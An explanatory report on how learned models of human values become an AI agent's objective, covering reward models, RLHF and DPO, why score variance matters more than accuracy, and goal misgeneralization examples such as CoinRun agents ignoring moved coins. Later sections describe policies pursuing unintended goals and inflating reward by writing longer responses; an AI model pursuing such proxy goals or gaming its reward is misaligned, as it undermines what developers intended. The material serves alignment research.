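# How a learned model of human values becomes, or fails to become, an AI agent's objective

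## What it means for a value model to be an agent's objective

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems act on what people want. Nobody can write down everything people want from an assistant or a household machine, so developers often collect human judgments and fit a model to them. The result is a value model, a broad term for any learned representation of what people want. It takes a description of a behavior or outcome and returns a score.

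Even an excellent value model has no effect on an agent's behavior unless engineers connect it to the system that acts, and its effect depends on how they connect it. They can train the system on the model's scores and then set the model aside. They can build the model into a planner that uses it before every action. Or they can give the agent several competing value models, each with a probability, and have it weigh all of them when it acts. "An AI that has learned human values" could describe any of these systems, although they behave quite differently.

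For example, the manufacturer of a household robot that tidies the kitchen after dinner might be unable to turn a whole family's wishes into rules. It could instead build a value model for the robot by showing people pairs of video clips of kitchen work, asking which clip they prefer, and fitting a network to the answers.

### The parts of a learning agent

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. *Introduction*, the opening chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on the subject, divides such a system into four parts. Nearly all such systems have a policy, a reward signal and a value function, and some also have a model of the environment.

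The policy is the rule that turns what the robot observes into what it does. Today it is usually a neural network that turns camera images into motor commands, and its behavior depends on many adjustable numbers called parameters. The reward function gives the robot a number at each step, such as +1 for a clean plate on the rack and −3 for a broken one. The return is the sum of the rewards over an evening. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a later chapter of the same textbook, writes it as $G_t = R_{t+1} + R_{t+2} + \dots + R_T$, where $R$ is the reward at each step after time $t$ and $T$ is the last step. Training aims to maximize the expected return, which is the average over everything that could happen by chance.

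A value function forecasts the total future reward from a given situation. A sink full of soaking pans earns no reward now, but its value is high because clean pans will follow. Despite its name, a value function does not describe human values. Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that "value" means a numerical forecast in reinforcement learning but a moral or ethical principle in writing on alignment, and that papers do not always distinguish the two.

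A world model (the textbook's "model of the environment") predicts what an action will lead to, such as water spilling if the robot tilts the pan a certain way. The robot can use this model to plan by comparing courses of action before trying any of them.

That leaves two kinds of value model. A reward model is a network fitted to human judgments that scores a policy's behavior while the policy is being trained. A learned utility scores outcomes, and a planning agent uses those scores to choose an action. The same network could serve as either, depending on whether engineers use it to train a policy or to choose actions. Both kinds reduce many preferences to one number. The family cares about clean counters, quiet after nine and a grandmother's teapot, but the model outputs a single score, such as 0.62, for all of them together. Lambert concludes that reward models, even at their best, compress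 a many-dimensional set of preferences in this way.

### Three connections, three formulas

**Training signal.** Engineers search for the policy parameters that earn the highest score from the reward model, and then deploy the policy alone:

$$\theta^{*}=\arg\max_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_{\theta}}\left[\hat r(\tau)\right],\qquad \text{then}\quad a_t\sim\pi_{\theta^{*}}(\cdot\mid o_t)$$

$\theta$ stands for the parameters, $\pi_\theta$ for the policy that has them, and $\tau$ for one whole evening of behavior. The hat on $\hat r$ marks a learned estimate, so $\hat r(\tau)$ is the reward model's score for that evening. $\mathbb{E}$ takes the average over the evenings the policy would produce, and $\arg\max$ gives the parameters that make this average largest. (Real training never reaches the true maximum, so in practice $\theta^{*}$ is the set of parameters at which training stopped.)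 On the right, $o_t$ is what the robot observes at time $t$ and $a_t$ is the action it takes. The reward model appears only on the left because reward shapes this end-to-end trained policy during training, but the policy uses no separate objective when it acts. For language models, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, write the same objective with prompts and answers in place of evenings, and subtract a penalty for drifting too far from the model that training started with.

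**Explicit utility.** Here the robot keeps the scorer on board and, at each step, picks the action whose predicted outcome scores highest:

$$a^{*}=\arg\max_{a}\;\sum_{s}B(s\mid a)\,\hat u(s)$$

This is the "utility agent" from *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016), with a learned utility $\hat u$ in place of a hand-written one. The sum runs over possible outcomes $s$, and $B(s\mid a)$ is the probability the world model gives outcome $s$ if the robot takes action $a$. Suppose moving the teapot has a 0.9 probability of leaving it safe on the shelf, which scores 1, and a 0.1 probability of breaking it, which scores −20. Moving the teapot then scores 0.9 − 2 = −1.1. Leaving it alone scores 0, so the robot leaves it alone.

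The formula covers a single action. A robot with an evening's work to do would have to score sequences of actions, as the PlaNet agent does. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes how PlaNet generates many candidate sequences, predicts where each would lead, and uses a learned model to estimate the total reward along the way. This model is called a reward model, but it functions as a learned utility because the planner uses it when choosing actions. An agent with a separate, replaceable scoring component like this is an explicit-objective agent.

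**Utility under uncertainty.** The robot spreads its bets over many possible accounts of what the family wants:

$$a^{*}=\arg\max_{a}\;\sum_{s}B(s\mid a)\sum_{u}C(u)\,u(s)$$

Each $u$ is one candidate utility function, and $C(u)$ is the probability the robot gives to that candidate being the right one. This notation is also Everitt and Hutter's. Agents of this type appear throughout the literature on assistance games. *AssistanceZero* (2025) describes these as games in which a user and an assistant share a reward function that the assistant does not know at the start. Suppose there are papers on the kitchen table. The robot gives probability 0.7 to "the family wants a clear table", on which clearing scores +1, and 0.3 to "somebody has sorted those papers", on which clearing scores −4. The expected score for clearing is 0.7 − 1.2 = −0.5, so the robot leaves the papers where they are, whereas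 a robot that acted only on the most likely candidate would clear them away.

The difference from explicit utility is smaller than it looks, because the inner sum, $\sum_u C(u)\,u(s)$, is itself a function of the outcome. As long as the probabilities stay fixed, the uncertain robot acts exactly like one that is certain of a single utility function, the $C$-weighted average of the candidates. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proves this for whole sequences of actions, adapting a result from 2007, and Everitt and Hutter note that an agent that used the same $C(u)$ at every step would do no value learning. Uncertainty matters once the probabilities can change. Suppose the robot can ask whose papers they are, and the annoyance lowers utility by 0.1. Asking then has an expected utility of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 − 0.1 = 0.6, higher than either clearing the table or leaving it, but only because the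 answer changes $C$.

### What happens if somebody replaces the value model today

A practical way to tell the three connections apart is to imagine replacing the value model. The manufacturer discovers that its current model ignores noise, and tonight it installs a better one that scores running the dishwasher after nine o'clock as bad.

Suppose engineers replace a household robot's value model with one that penalizes noise at night. If the old model was a training signal, the robot still starts the dishwasher at ten, because its policy doesn't consult the value model. Its behavior changes only after engineers train the policy further against the new model and deploy the new parameters. If the value model is an explicit utility, the robot leaves the dishwasher off that same evening, because its planner now scores the same predictions with the new model. If the robot is uncertain which of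 several value models is right, there is no single model to replace, and its behavior changes when the probabilities it assigns to them change. Adding "they hate noise at night" as a candidate with a probability of 0.01 will usually not affect what the robot does. A parent's request, "not after nine, please," may affect it a lot if the robot treats the request as evidence.

Animal psychologists run much the same test on rats. A rat learns to press a lever for sugar pellets. The experimenters then remove the lever and make the pellets nauseating. Rats with a modest amount of training press less as soon as the lever comes back. Heavily trained rats keep pressing out of habit, much as a policy keeps behaving the same way when someone changes its reward model without training it further.

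Real systems can mix the connections. In best-of-N sampling, a trained language model writes several answers and a reward model picks one, so the reward model is used when the system runs as well as in training. Replacing it immediately changes which answers are picked, but not the candidates. The swap test therefore works better for classifying components than whole products. It also covers only the value model that engineers can access. If training has left something like an objective inside the policy network itself, replacing the separate value model will not change that objective.

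### Accuracy, performance and pursuit

Discussions of whether a system "has" human values tend to group together three different claims: that the value model is accurate, that the system scores well according to it, and that the system pursues what the model describes.

The standard measure of a reward model's accuracy, as Razin and colleagues define it, is the proportion of pairs of outputs that the model ranks in the same order as the true preferences. This proportion depends on which pairs are tested. A value model could rank clips of human cleaners correctly and still misrank clips of the strange things a half-trained robot does with a sponge. Razin and colleagues warn that accuracy on a benchmark can mislead for this reason.

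Even perfect accuracy does not guarantee that a value model will train an agent well. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but the usual training methods also need the scores to be some distance apart. If the kitchen value model gives 0.500, 0.501 and 0.502 to the three things the robot currently tends to do, training will barely change the robot's behavior, even if that order is correct. Razin and colleagues prove that the time a policy needs to improve by a fixed amount has a lower bound that scales as the variance of the scores, over outputs the policy is likely to produce, to the power −1/3. Reducing the variance by a factor of a thousand therefore raises the bound tenfold. They also prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that ranks nearly every pair of outputs wrongly. That second proof assumes a simplified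 policy with a separate adjustable number for every possible output, so it shows that this can happen, but not how often. In their experiments on language models of up to 8 billion parameters, a stand-in reward model with more widely spread scores sometimes trained a better policy than the true reward did.

A planner with a correct learned utility can still fail if its world model is wrong. If the robot's world model doesn't include the fact that wet floors are slippery, the robot will break plates even though its utility ranks broken plates last. Better predictions would fix this problem, but not a bias in the utility. Ngo and colleagues observe that when the utility is biased, a better world model could make matters worse, because the agent would plan more competently toward the wrong thing.

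A robot can get top scores from an accurate value model in training and still learn the wrong goal. Suppose every cup on a table in the training kitchens was dirty. A policy that cleans whatever is dirty would get full marks, and so would one that puts every cup it sees in the dishwasher. In a real home, the second policy would take away a mug of hot tea that somebody had just set down, without spilling any. The value model would give a clip of this a low score, but the deployed policy runs without the value model. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization, in which a policy behaves well in training but competently pursues a different goal in a new situation. It differs from ordinary incompetence, such as dropping the mug.

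An agent can also pursue an objective and perform badly at it. A robot with a worn gripper may try to clean the dishes in every kitchen it is put in, but break one dish in ten.

Some of the confusion comes from how the field defines its terms. The textbook chapters describe maximizing total reward as the agent's "sole objective" and present the hypothesis that all goals and purposes amount to maximizing such a signal. This works well for posing a problem because it fixes what counts as a solution, but it is not a finding about what a trained network responds to. The same textbook notes that the policy alone is enough to determine behavior.

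### What "the policy's goal" can mean

In an explicit-objective agent, engineers can point to the goal, which is the component whose output the planner maximizes. Policies trained end to end have no such component, and writers apply the word "goal" to these policies in two ways.

An agent's objective can be defined by the mechanism that produces its choices. Ngo and colleagues count a policy as planning toward an internally represented goal if its choices consistently rest on predictions of which behaviors will bring about "some favored set of outcomes". By this definition, the tea-removing robot has the goal of cups in the dishwasher only if something in its network represents that outcome and drives its choice of action. A single network with no separate planner could in principle work this way, with the outcomes, predictions and plans all implicit in its parameters. When Ngo and colleagues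 wrote, it was an open question how far existing policies did so.

The other way to define an agent's objective is by how the agent behaves in new situations. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah and colleagues state that their definition does not require an internal representation of a goal, or a "desire" to pursue it. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) distinguishes the intended objective, which is the reward used in training, from the behavioral objective, which is the reward the agent appears to optimize once its surroundings change. To test for misgeneralization, it compares how probable the policy's behavior in the new environment is under two hypotheses: that the policy is an agent optimizing some reward, or that it is a "device", which optimizes nothing. The goal has misgeneralized if the behavior is more probable under the agent hypothesis and the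 intended reward is low.

From here on, "the policy's goal" is meant in the behavioral sense, and this report uses the word "internal" to mark claims about mechanism. The behavioral sense assumes less, and the early evidence supports it better. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) judged that the examples known by then conclusively showed only behavioral goal misgeneralization. However, the same behavior can fit more than one goal. If a robot has cleared dirty cups from the table on a hundred evenings, its behavior fits "clean what is dirty" and "load every cup" equally well. Seeing what it does with a fresh mug of tea would show which goal it has.

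## How a reward model trains a policy

Value models serve as training signals mainly for language models. The usual procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became widely known with the release of ChatGPT. Developers start with a model that has learned to follow instructions by imitating good answers. This model is the initial policy. It observes a prompt and acts by writing a response. It could answer any prompt in many ways, and its parameters determine the probability of each.

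### From comparisons to scores

Annotators choose between two written responses to the same prompt, much like choosing between two clips of kitchen work. Lambert, for example, asked two chatbots for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. Most readers could pick a favorite, even though no rule can grade the poems as it could grade answers to "Who is the president of the United States?"

Turning choices into scores takes an assumption about how the two relate. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, in which the probability of choosing one response over another depends only on the gap between their scores:

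$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x)=\frac{e^{\hat r(x,y_c)}}{e^{\hat r(x,y_c)}+e^{\hat r(x,y_r)}}=\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_c)-\hat r(x,y_r)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_c$ the chosen response, $y_r$ the rejected one, and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. A gap of 0 predicts an even split, and a gap of 2 predicts that 88% of choices go to the higher-scoring response. Developers fit the reward model by minimizing the average of this loss over all recorded comparisons:

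$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_c)-\hat r(x,y_r)\big)$$

The loss is 0.13 when the chosen response scores 2 points higher than the rejected one, 0.69 when the scores tie, and 2.13 when it scores 2 points lower. The reward model is usually a language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number.

Only differences between scores matter, so adding 5 to every score would leave every prediction unchanged. Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, calls the Bradley–Terry model "a useful approximation, not a law of nature". For example, if half the annotators love a response and half hate it, the fitted gap between its score and the alternative's is zero, just as it would be if everyone had tossed a coin. The annotators' choices also don't show how much better the chosen response was. Meta's Llama 2 developers added a margin to the loss so that strongly preferred responses would outscore the rejected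 ones by more, but the Llama 3 developers removed it after seeing diminishing benefits at scale.

### What an update does

With the reward model fixed, training adjusts the policy's parameters $\theta$ to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\hat r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The first term is the average score of the policy's responses. The second is a penalty for moving away from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the starting model. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of $\ln(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the responses the policy writes. At $\beta=0.05$, a response that has become ten times as likely as it was at the start loses 0.05 × ln 10, or about 0.12, from its score. The penalty helps preserve what the model already does well and limits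 how far training can exploit flaws in the score.

Training runs in a loop. The policy writes responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, the frozen copy supplies the drift penalty, and an optimizer changes the policy's parameters a little. Then the policy writes new responses, and the cycle repeats, often for thousands of batches. The methods that compute the change belong to a family called policy gradient, and in their simplest form each sampled response contributes

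$$\Delta\theta\;\propto\;\big(\hat r(x,y)-b\big)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

The gradient on the right is the direction to move the parameters to make this response more likely. The bracket is a number, the response's score minus a baseline $b$, such as the average score of the other responses to the same prompt. If the policy writes two responses and they score 0.7 and 0.3, the brackets are +0.4 and −0.4, so the update makes the first response more likely and the second less likely. Subtracting a baseline reduces noise in the updates without changing their average direction.

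The formula follows from one line of calculus. Since $\nabla\pi=\pi\,\nabla\log\pi$, the gradient of the average score is

$$\nabla_\theta\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\hat r(x,y)=\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\hat r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

The right-hand side is an average over the policy's own responses, so a sample of them is enough to estimate it. The reward enters only as a multiplier, so the calculation doesn't depend on how the reward model produced it. A person could score the responses instead.

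The policy's input is the prompt and the words it has written so far, not the reward. A reward of 0.7, for example, affects the network only after the response is finished, when it sets the size and sign of a change to the network's parameters. That change strengthens whatever computation produced the response, so the reward alone does not determine what goal, if any, the policy ends up with.

Updates also act only on responses that the policy writes. If it never produces an excellent answer, no score can make that answer more common. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) supports this. The study applied reinforcement learning to a language model at several early stages of its initial training and measured how often at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem was correct. The higher this figure was before reinforcement learning, the higher it generally was afterwards.

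When training ends, developers deploy the policy without the reward model or the frozen copy. In *Rufus-Air* (2026), an openly published training recipe, the released model is the policy from iteration 29 of the last stage. That stage used 75,815 prompts from HH-RLHF, a dataset of human comparisons, but ignored the recorded human choices. A publicly available reward model supplied all the scores, which were combined with a length penalty. Human judgment influenced this stage only through whatever data had earlier shaped the reward model.

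### Training without a learned reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains the policy on the comparisons themselves. It relies on a mathematical property of the objective above. The policy that maximizes it is the starting model with each response's probability multiplied by $e^{\hat r/\beta}$ and then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. Solving for the score gives

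$$\hat r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+c(x)$$

The constant $c(x)$ is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from another. Developers can therefore put this expression into the Bradley–Terry loss and adjust the policy directly, with no separate reward model. yaaang's *From Bradley-Terry to InfoNCE* describes DPO as Bradley–Terry "with a specific score". The drawback is that basic DPO learns from a fixed set of responses, often written by other models. *Rufus-Air* uses reinforcement learning instead of DPO so that the reward acts on what its own policy writes.

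On tasks with verifiable answers, an automatic checker can replace human judgment. The checker compares the final answer to a math problem with the known solution, or runs the policy's code against tests. Wolfe, in *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)*, notes that this kind of training differs from RLHF mainly in where the reward comes from. Developers who use checkers often drop the drift penalty, according to Lambert. A checker still only approximates what its developers want. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, point out that math checkers usually ignore the intermediate steps and sometimes misread the answer, and that tests cover only part of what a program should do.

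### Why an accurate reward model can train a policy slowly

The spread of a reward model's scores can matter a lot, as a small example shows. Suppose a user asks how to get burnt rice off a steel pan, and the policy is equally likely to give any of three answers. Reward model A ranks the answers correctly but gives them almost the same score, while reward model B swaps the top two but spreads its scores widely. If the policy has one adjustable number per response, the gradient for each number is $p(r-\bar r)$, where $p$ is the response's probability, $r$ its score and $\bar r$ the average score.

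| Response | True value | Score from A | Gradient under A | Score from B | Gradient under B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throw the pan away | 0 | 0.50 | −0.003 | 0 | −0.21 |
| Soak it overnight | 0.9 | 0.51 | 0 | 1 | 0.12 |
| Simmer baking soda in it, then scrub | 1 | 0.52 | 0.003 | 0.9 | 0.09 |

Model A ranks all three pairs correctly and model B ranks only two correctly, yet B pushes the policy away from the useless answer about 63 times as strongly. In the first small training step, the average true value of the policy's answers rises about 60 times as much under B. With unlimited training and no drift penalty, A would eventually produce the better policy, because its policy would settle on baking soda (worth 1) and B's on soaking (worth 0.9). But training budgets are limited, and developers commonly stop after a few passes through the data.

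Razin and colleagues' lower bound on training time, which is proportional to the variance of the scores to the power −1/3, applies to language models in general, not only to this simplified policy. It also depends on how large an improvement developers want, the drift penalty, the maximum length of a response and how sensitive the network's outputs are to its parameters. The proof starts from an earlier result that the gradient shrinks when the scores of likely responses are close together. A small gradient alone would not guarantee slow training, since it might grow quickly after a few steps, but Razin and colleagues show that the higher derivatives shrink too, which rules this out. Actual training can take longer than the bound. In the pan example, B's variance is about 3,000 times A's, which makes the minimum time under A about 14 times as long, but the actual difference in early progress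 is larger.

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters. Human judgments are expensive, so an existing reward model called ArmoRM served as the true reward and relabeled a public dataset of comparisons. They fitted five reward models to these labels, lowering the share of comparisons between the policy's own responses in steps from 100% for the first model to zero for the fifth. They made a sixth by dividing the true reward's scores by a thousand on half the prompts, which left the ranking of responses to each prompt unchanged. With all six on a common scale, the sixth had a variance of 0.111. The other five had variances from 0.314 to 0.630, although they ranked only 59% to 66% of the policy's own responses correctly.

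The perfectly accurate model raised the true reward significantly more slowly than less accurate ones. Across the six models, the gain in true reward after the first epoch of training had a correlation of 0.83 with variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses, and 0.94 with an average of variance and accuracy, which was the best predictor. The true reward had a variance of only 0.256, and training with an imperfect model pulled ahead of training with the true reward in the first couple of epochs. Over longer runs, the true reward leveled off sooner under the imperfect models and sometimes fell.

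Six reward models are a small sample, and one of them was designed to be accurate and slow. Razin and colleagues acknowledge that whether accuracy correlates positively or negatively with results depends on which reward models are compared. In a repeat with a 1-billion-parameter model, the correlation for variance alone fell to 0.41, while the combined measure still reached 0.89. In another version, where the five fitted reward models had similar variances, the correlations were only 0.26 and 0.29. The experiments support the claim that very low variance slows training, but they don't show that developers can choose well among ordinary reward models by variance alone.

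Multiplying A's scores by 100 would make its gradients larger, but this may not help in real training. Some training methods already rescale scores automatically. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), for example, divides each response's lead over the group average by the standard deviation of the group's scores, as *Language model reinforcement learning at a glance* explains. In the pan example, this would nearly remove A's disadvantage, since the gradients become −0.41, 0 and 0.41 under A and −0.47, 0.27 and 0.20 under B. But the example uses exact gradients, while real training estimates them from a few sampled responses. When the true gradient is tiny, most of the estimate can be noise, and rescaling amplifies that noise too. Razin and colleagues found in preliminary tests that multiplying the rewards did not change their results, though they leave open the possibility that subtler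 rescaling, or more samples per prompt, might help.

Low variance can also come from combining many criteria in one score. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026) analyzes reward models that grade a response on several criteria and average the grades. If the grades have equal variance and are not perfectly correlated, their average varies less than any one of them. With two unrelated criteria, such as politeness and factual accuracy, averaging halves the variance.

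None of this applies when a reward model picks among finished responses instead of training the policy. This method, called best-of-N sampling, uses only the order of the scores, and Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it. Model A, which trains the policy so slowly, would pick the baking-soda answer whenever it was among the candidates.

### Different starting models need different reward models

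Variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model, because it reflects only the responses that the policy is likely to write. If a reward model gives one excellent response a high score and every other response the same low score, a policy that writes the excellent response one time in five will learn from it quickly, but a policy that writes it one time in a million will almost always receive identical scores and will barely change. Razin and colleagues prove that there are pairs of reward models for which the first trains one group of starting policies quickly and another arbitrarily slowly, while the second does the reverse.

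They found the same dependence in practice when they used four public reward models to train several small language models from the Pythia and Llama 3.2 families. The reward models had scored 90.9, 88.4, 74.5 and 65.4 on RewardBench, a standard accuracy benchmark, but the one that raised the true reward the most differed between starting models. The one with the lowest benchmark score produced the highest variance for every policy. The scores it gave rose fastest in training, but it was inaccurate, so the true reward did not rise to match. A benchmark with a single ranking of reward models cannot capture this dependence on the policy.

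Accuracy also counts every misranked pair as equally harmful, but Shang and colleagues prove that some mistakes speed up training. If the policy in the pan example instead recommends soaking 60% of the time, baking soda 1% and throwing the pan away 39%, then with the true values as scores, the gradient is 0.21 for soaking and only 0.0045 for baking soda. Soaking gains so much that baking soda, the best answer, becomes less likely at first despite having the highest score. If the reward model wrongly gave soaking a 0, baking soda would be the only answer with a positive gradient. Shang and colleagues show that a mediocre but common response can delay learning the best response for an arbitrarily long time when the best response is rare enough.

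The same thing can happen with automatic checkers that give partial credit. Shang and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to satisfy two formatting constraints at once. When the model already met one constraint much more often than the other, giving half a point for each could lead it to learn only the easier one, while rewarding it only when it met both could teach it both. In some cases, though, partial credit worked where the stricter reward failed.

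They also trained four language models with 13 reward models each and compared the reward models' accuracy with the resulting gain in true reward, which they again measured with another reward model in place of human judgment. The correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. A revised accuracy measure, which does not penalize a misranking if the worse response still scores below the policy's average, usually predicted results better, but its correlation did not exceed 0.4 either.

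Developers of larger systems report similar trouble. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) compares reward models of different sizes and finds that a higher RewardBench score does not necessarily produce a better policy. Policies trained with the 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to raise their scores by writing longer responses. Training with the 72-billion-parameter model kept response length much more stable and gave about 3% higher accuracy on a mathematics test. *R-Align* (2026) trained two copies of the same 8-billion-parameter policy, each with a different reward model of comparable benchmark accuracy. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but on independent tests of science, coding and following instructions, one policy kept improving while the other's results collapsed.

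## Why an accurate reward need not become the policy's goal

Suppose a reward model never makes a mistake. It would score any behavior exactly as people would on reflection, and its scores are far enough apart to train a policy quickly. The policy could still end up pursuing something else. The argument for this has four steps:

1. Training compares policies only on the situations that occur in it.
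2. Many goals recommend the same actions in those situations.
3. Reward cannot separate goals that recommend the same actions, however accurate it would be elsewhere.
4. The goal a policy acquires therefore depends on what its network already contains and what it learns most easily.

If the argument is right, a policy may acquire the wrong goal even under a perfect reward, but it doesn't follow that this will happen or that it happens often.

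### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known demonstration is in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, in which Langosco and colleagues trained agents to play a video game called CoinRun. A character starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns its only reward, 10 points, for reaching a coin. The training levels varied in layout, but the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall, and reaching it ended the level. After training, the researchers moved the coin to random places that the character could reach. The agent still got past the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

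The reward function was accurate, since it would have given 10 points for a coin anywhere. That accuracy could not affect training, because the coin was always at the right-hand end. One developer could give 10 points for getting the coin, while another, with no interest in coins, gave 10 points for reaching the right-hand end. Suppose both start from the same network, use the same random numbers, and apply the same policy-gradient updates, in which reward enters only as a multiplier. On every training level the two rewards arrive at the same moment and have the same size, so the first update is identical. Both policies then play the next level identically, which makes the next update identical too, and both developers finish with exactly the same parameters. When the coin moves, this policy cannot satisfy both developers, and nothing in its training favored the one who wanted coins.

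In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm, averaging over 10 training runs and 1,000 episodes. Their agent earned almost the same reward when they made the coin invisible, so it collected coins mostly by accident. The original agents missed displaced coins less often than an agent that couldn't see the coin would have, which suggests that the coin slightly influenced their behavior.

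### How much the training situations settle

Besides using reward, many developers penalize large parameters, and RLHF usually adds its drift penalty. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) describes this kind of selection on a network's internal structure as usually very coarse. A penalty on large parameters might favor a simple goal over a complicated one, regardless of which the developers intended.

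Many different goals can agree on a handful of situations. *Goal Misgeneralization* gives the example of an assistant that learns to book flights from two of Alice's past choices. Both times she took the only nonstop flight, which left at night, over one-stop flights that were cheaper or left by day. Alice dislikes stops, night flights and high prices, with weights of −5, −3 and −1. But weights of −5, +2 and +1 explain both choices equally well, and an assistant that learned those would book her the most expensive night flight whenever every option was nonstop. This assistant learns a utility rather than a policy, but in both cases more than one goal can fit the training data. Richer data would rule out some of these goals, and many of the rest would recommend the same actions in deployment too, so the ambiguity does harm only where the remaining goals recommend different actions.

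In most real training, the intended goal and its rivals sometimes conflict, so reward can separate them, but it may favor the intended goal too weakly to matter. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) make this precise in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. They consider a proxy goal, such as "go to the corner" for a mouse whose cheese is usually in the corner of a maze. If returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $\alpha$ is the share of training levels on which pursuing the proxy can reduce reward, then a policy that always pursues the proxy loses at most 1 on those levels and nothing on the others. Its average return is therefore within $\alpha$ of the best possible. Real training stops somewhere short of the optimum, say within $\varepsilon$ of it, so if $\alpha\le\varepsilon$, training can end with a policy that pursues the proxy.

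The loss in deployment can be much larger. If pursuing the proxy can lose more than $C$ on a share $\beta$ of deployment levels, the same policy can fall short by more than $\beta C$. With $\alpha=0.01$, $\beta=0.9$ and $C=0.8$, a policy that falls short by at most 0.01 in training can fall short by more than 0.72 in deployment. The theorem proves that such a policy exists among the acceptable ones. It doesn't account for the network's tendencies, so it gives no probability that training will produce this policy.

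Shah and colleagues built a small example in which an agent's training gave it only weak evidence that its goal was to collect apples rather than shields. The agent earned a point for each apple and lost a point whenever a monster caught it. It could pick up shields for protection but earned nothing for them. They trained it on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always around and shields were worth having. In 200-step episodes, it kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, at the expense of apples. It had eaten some apples in training and had never earned a point for a shield, so its experience contained the information needed to separate the two goals. But a policy that overvalued shields did well enough over 25 steps. Agents trained on 100-step episodes met situations without monsters and behaved almost exactly like agents trained on 200-step episodes.

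### Does broader training remove the ambiguity?

The shield example suggests an obvious reply to the whole argument, which is to train on more varied situations. This worked well in CoinRun. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behavior when the coin was moved. Shah and colleagues found that scattering coins over the last 20% of each level was enough to make the agent go after coins anywhere. This worked less well in mazes. When Langosco and colleagues varied the cheese's position within a region in the upper right corner, the agent kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

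Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose a more systematic version, minimax-regret training, in which an adversary searches for levels where the current policy has high regret and the policy trains on those. Regret is the gap between the policy's expected return on a level and the best achievable there. A mouse that ignores cheese has high regret wherever the cheese is away from the corner, so the adversary keeps producing such mazes until the mouse goes to the cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the minimax-regret optimum is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible return under any mix of levels the adversary could have used. In their grid-world experiments, existing regret-based methods were more robust than ordinary training on random levels, but sometimes still produced policies that pursued the proxy goal.

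The guarantee requires that developers can create the situations that matter and have the right reward in them. It also assumes that the policy can observe which level it is in, and the bound is weaker when it can't. These assumptions are reasonable for mazes but not for an assistant that works in the real world. Shah and colleagues point out that many features never vary in training. An assistant that learned to schedule Alice's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic might have acquired the goal of booking restaurants or of arranging whatever she prefers. No amount of pre-pandemic data would have distinguished the two, so developers would have had to think of a pandemic in advance.

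Hubinger and colleagues add a counting argument. If training reaches simpler goals first, and a simpler goal is one that takes fewer bits to describe, then an intended goal of 20 bits has about a million simpler rivals, and each extra bit doubles that number. They conclude that ruling out every rival of a very complicated goal would be very difficult, though not impossible. The count is somewhat pessimistic, since one well-chosen situation can eliminate many rivals at once. Broader training therefore weakens the argument to the extent that developers can anticipate the situations the agent will face in deployment.

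### What a network learns most easily

When several goals fit the reward equally well, something other than the reward determines which one the agent learns. In another of the maze experiments, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went for the gem 89% of the time over 102 trials, excluding cases where it had to cross the line to reach the gem. Color and shape had predicted reward equally well, so the preference for color came from the network and the training method.

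The same reward can produce different proxies in two parts of one agent. The CoinRun method trains a value function alongside the policy. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the policy ran straight through it in all 114 cases. The value function's forecast was highest just before the wall, and in a test on 950 images, the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to its output. So although the reward accurately tracked getting the coin, the policy had learned to go right and the value function had learned to favor being at the wall.

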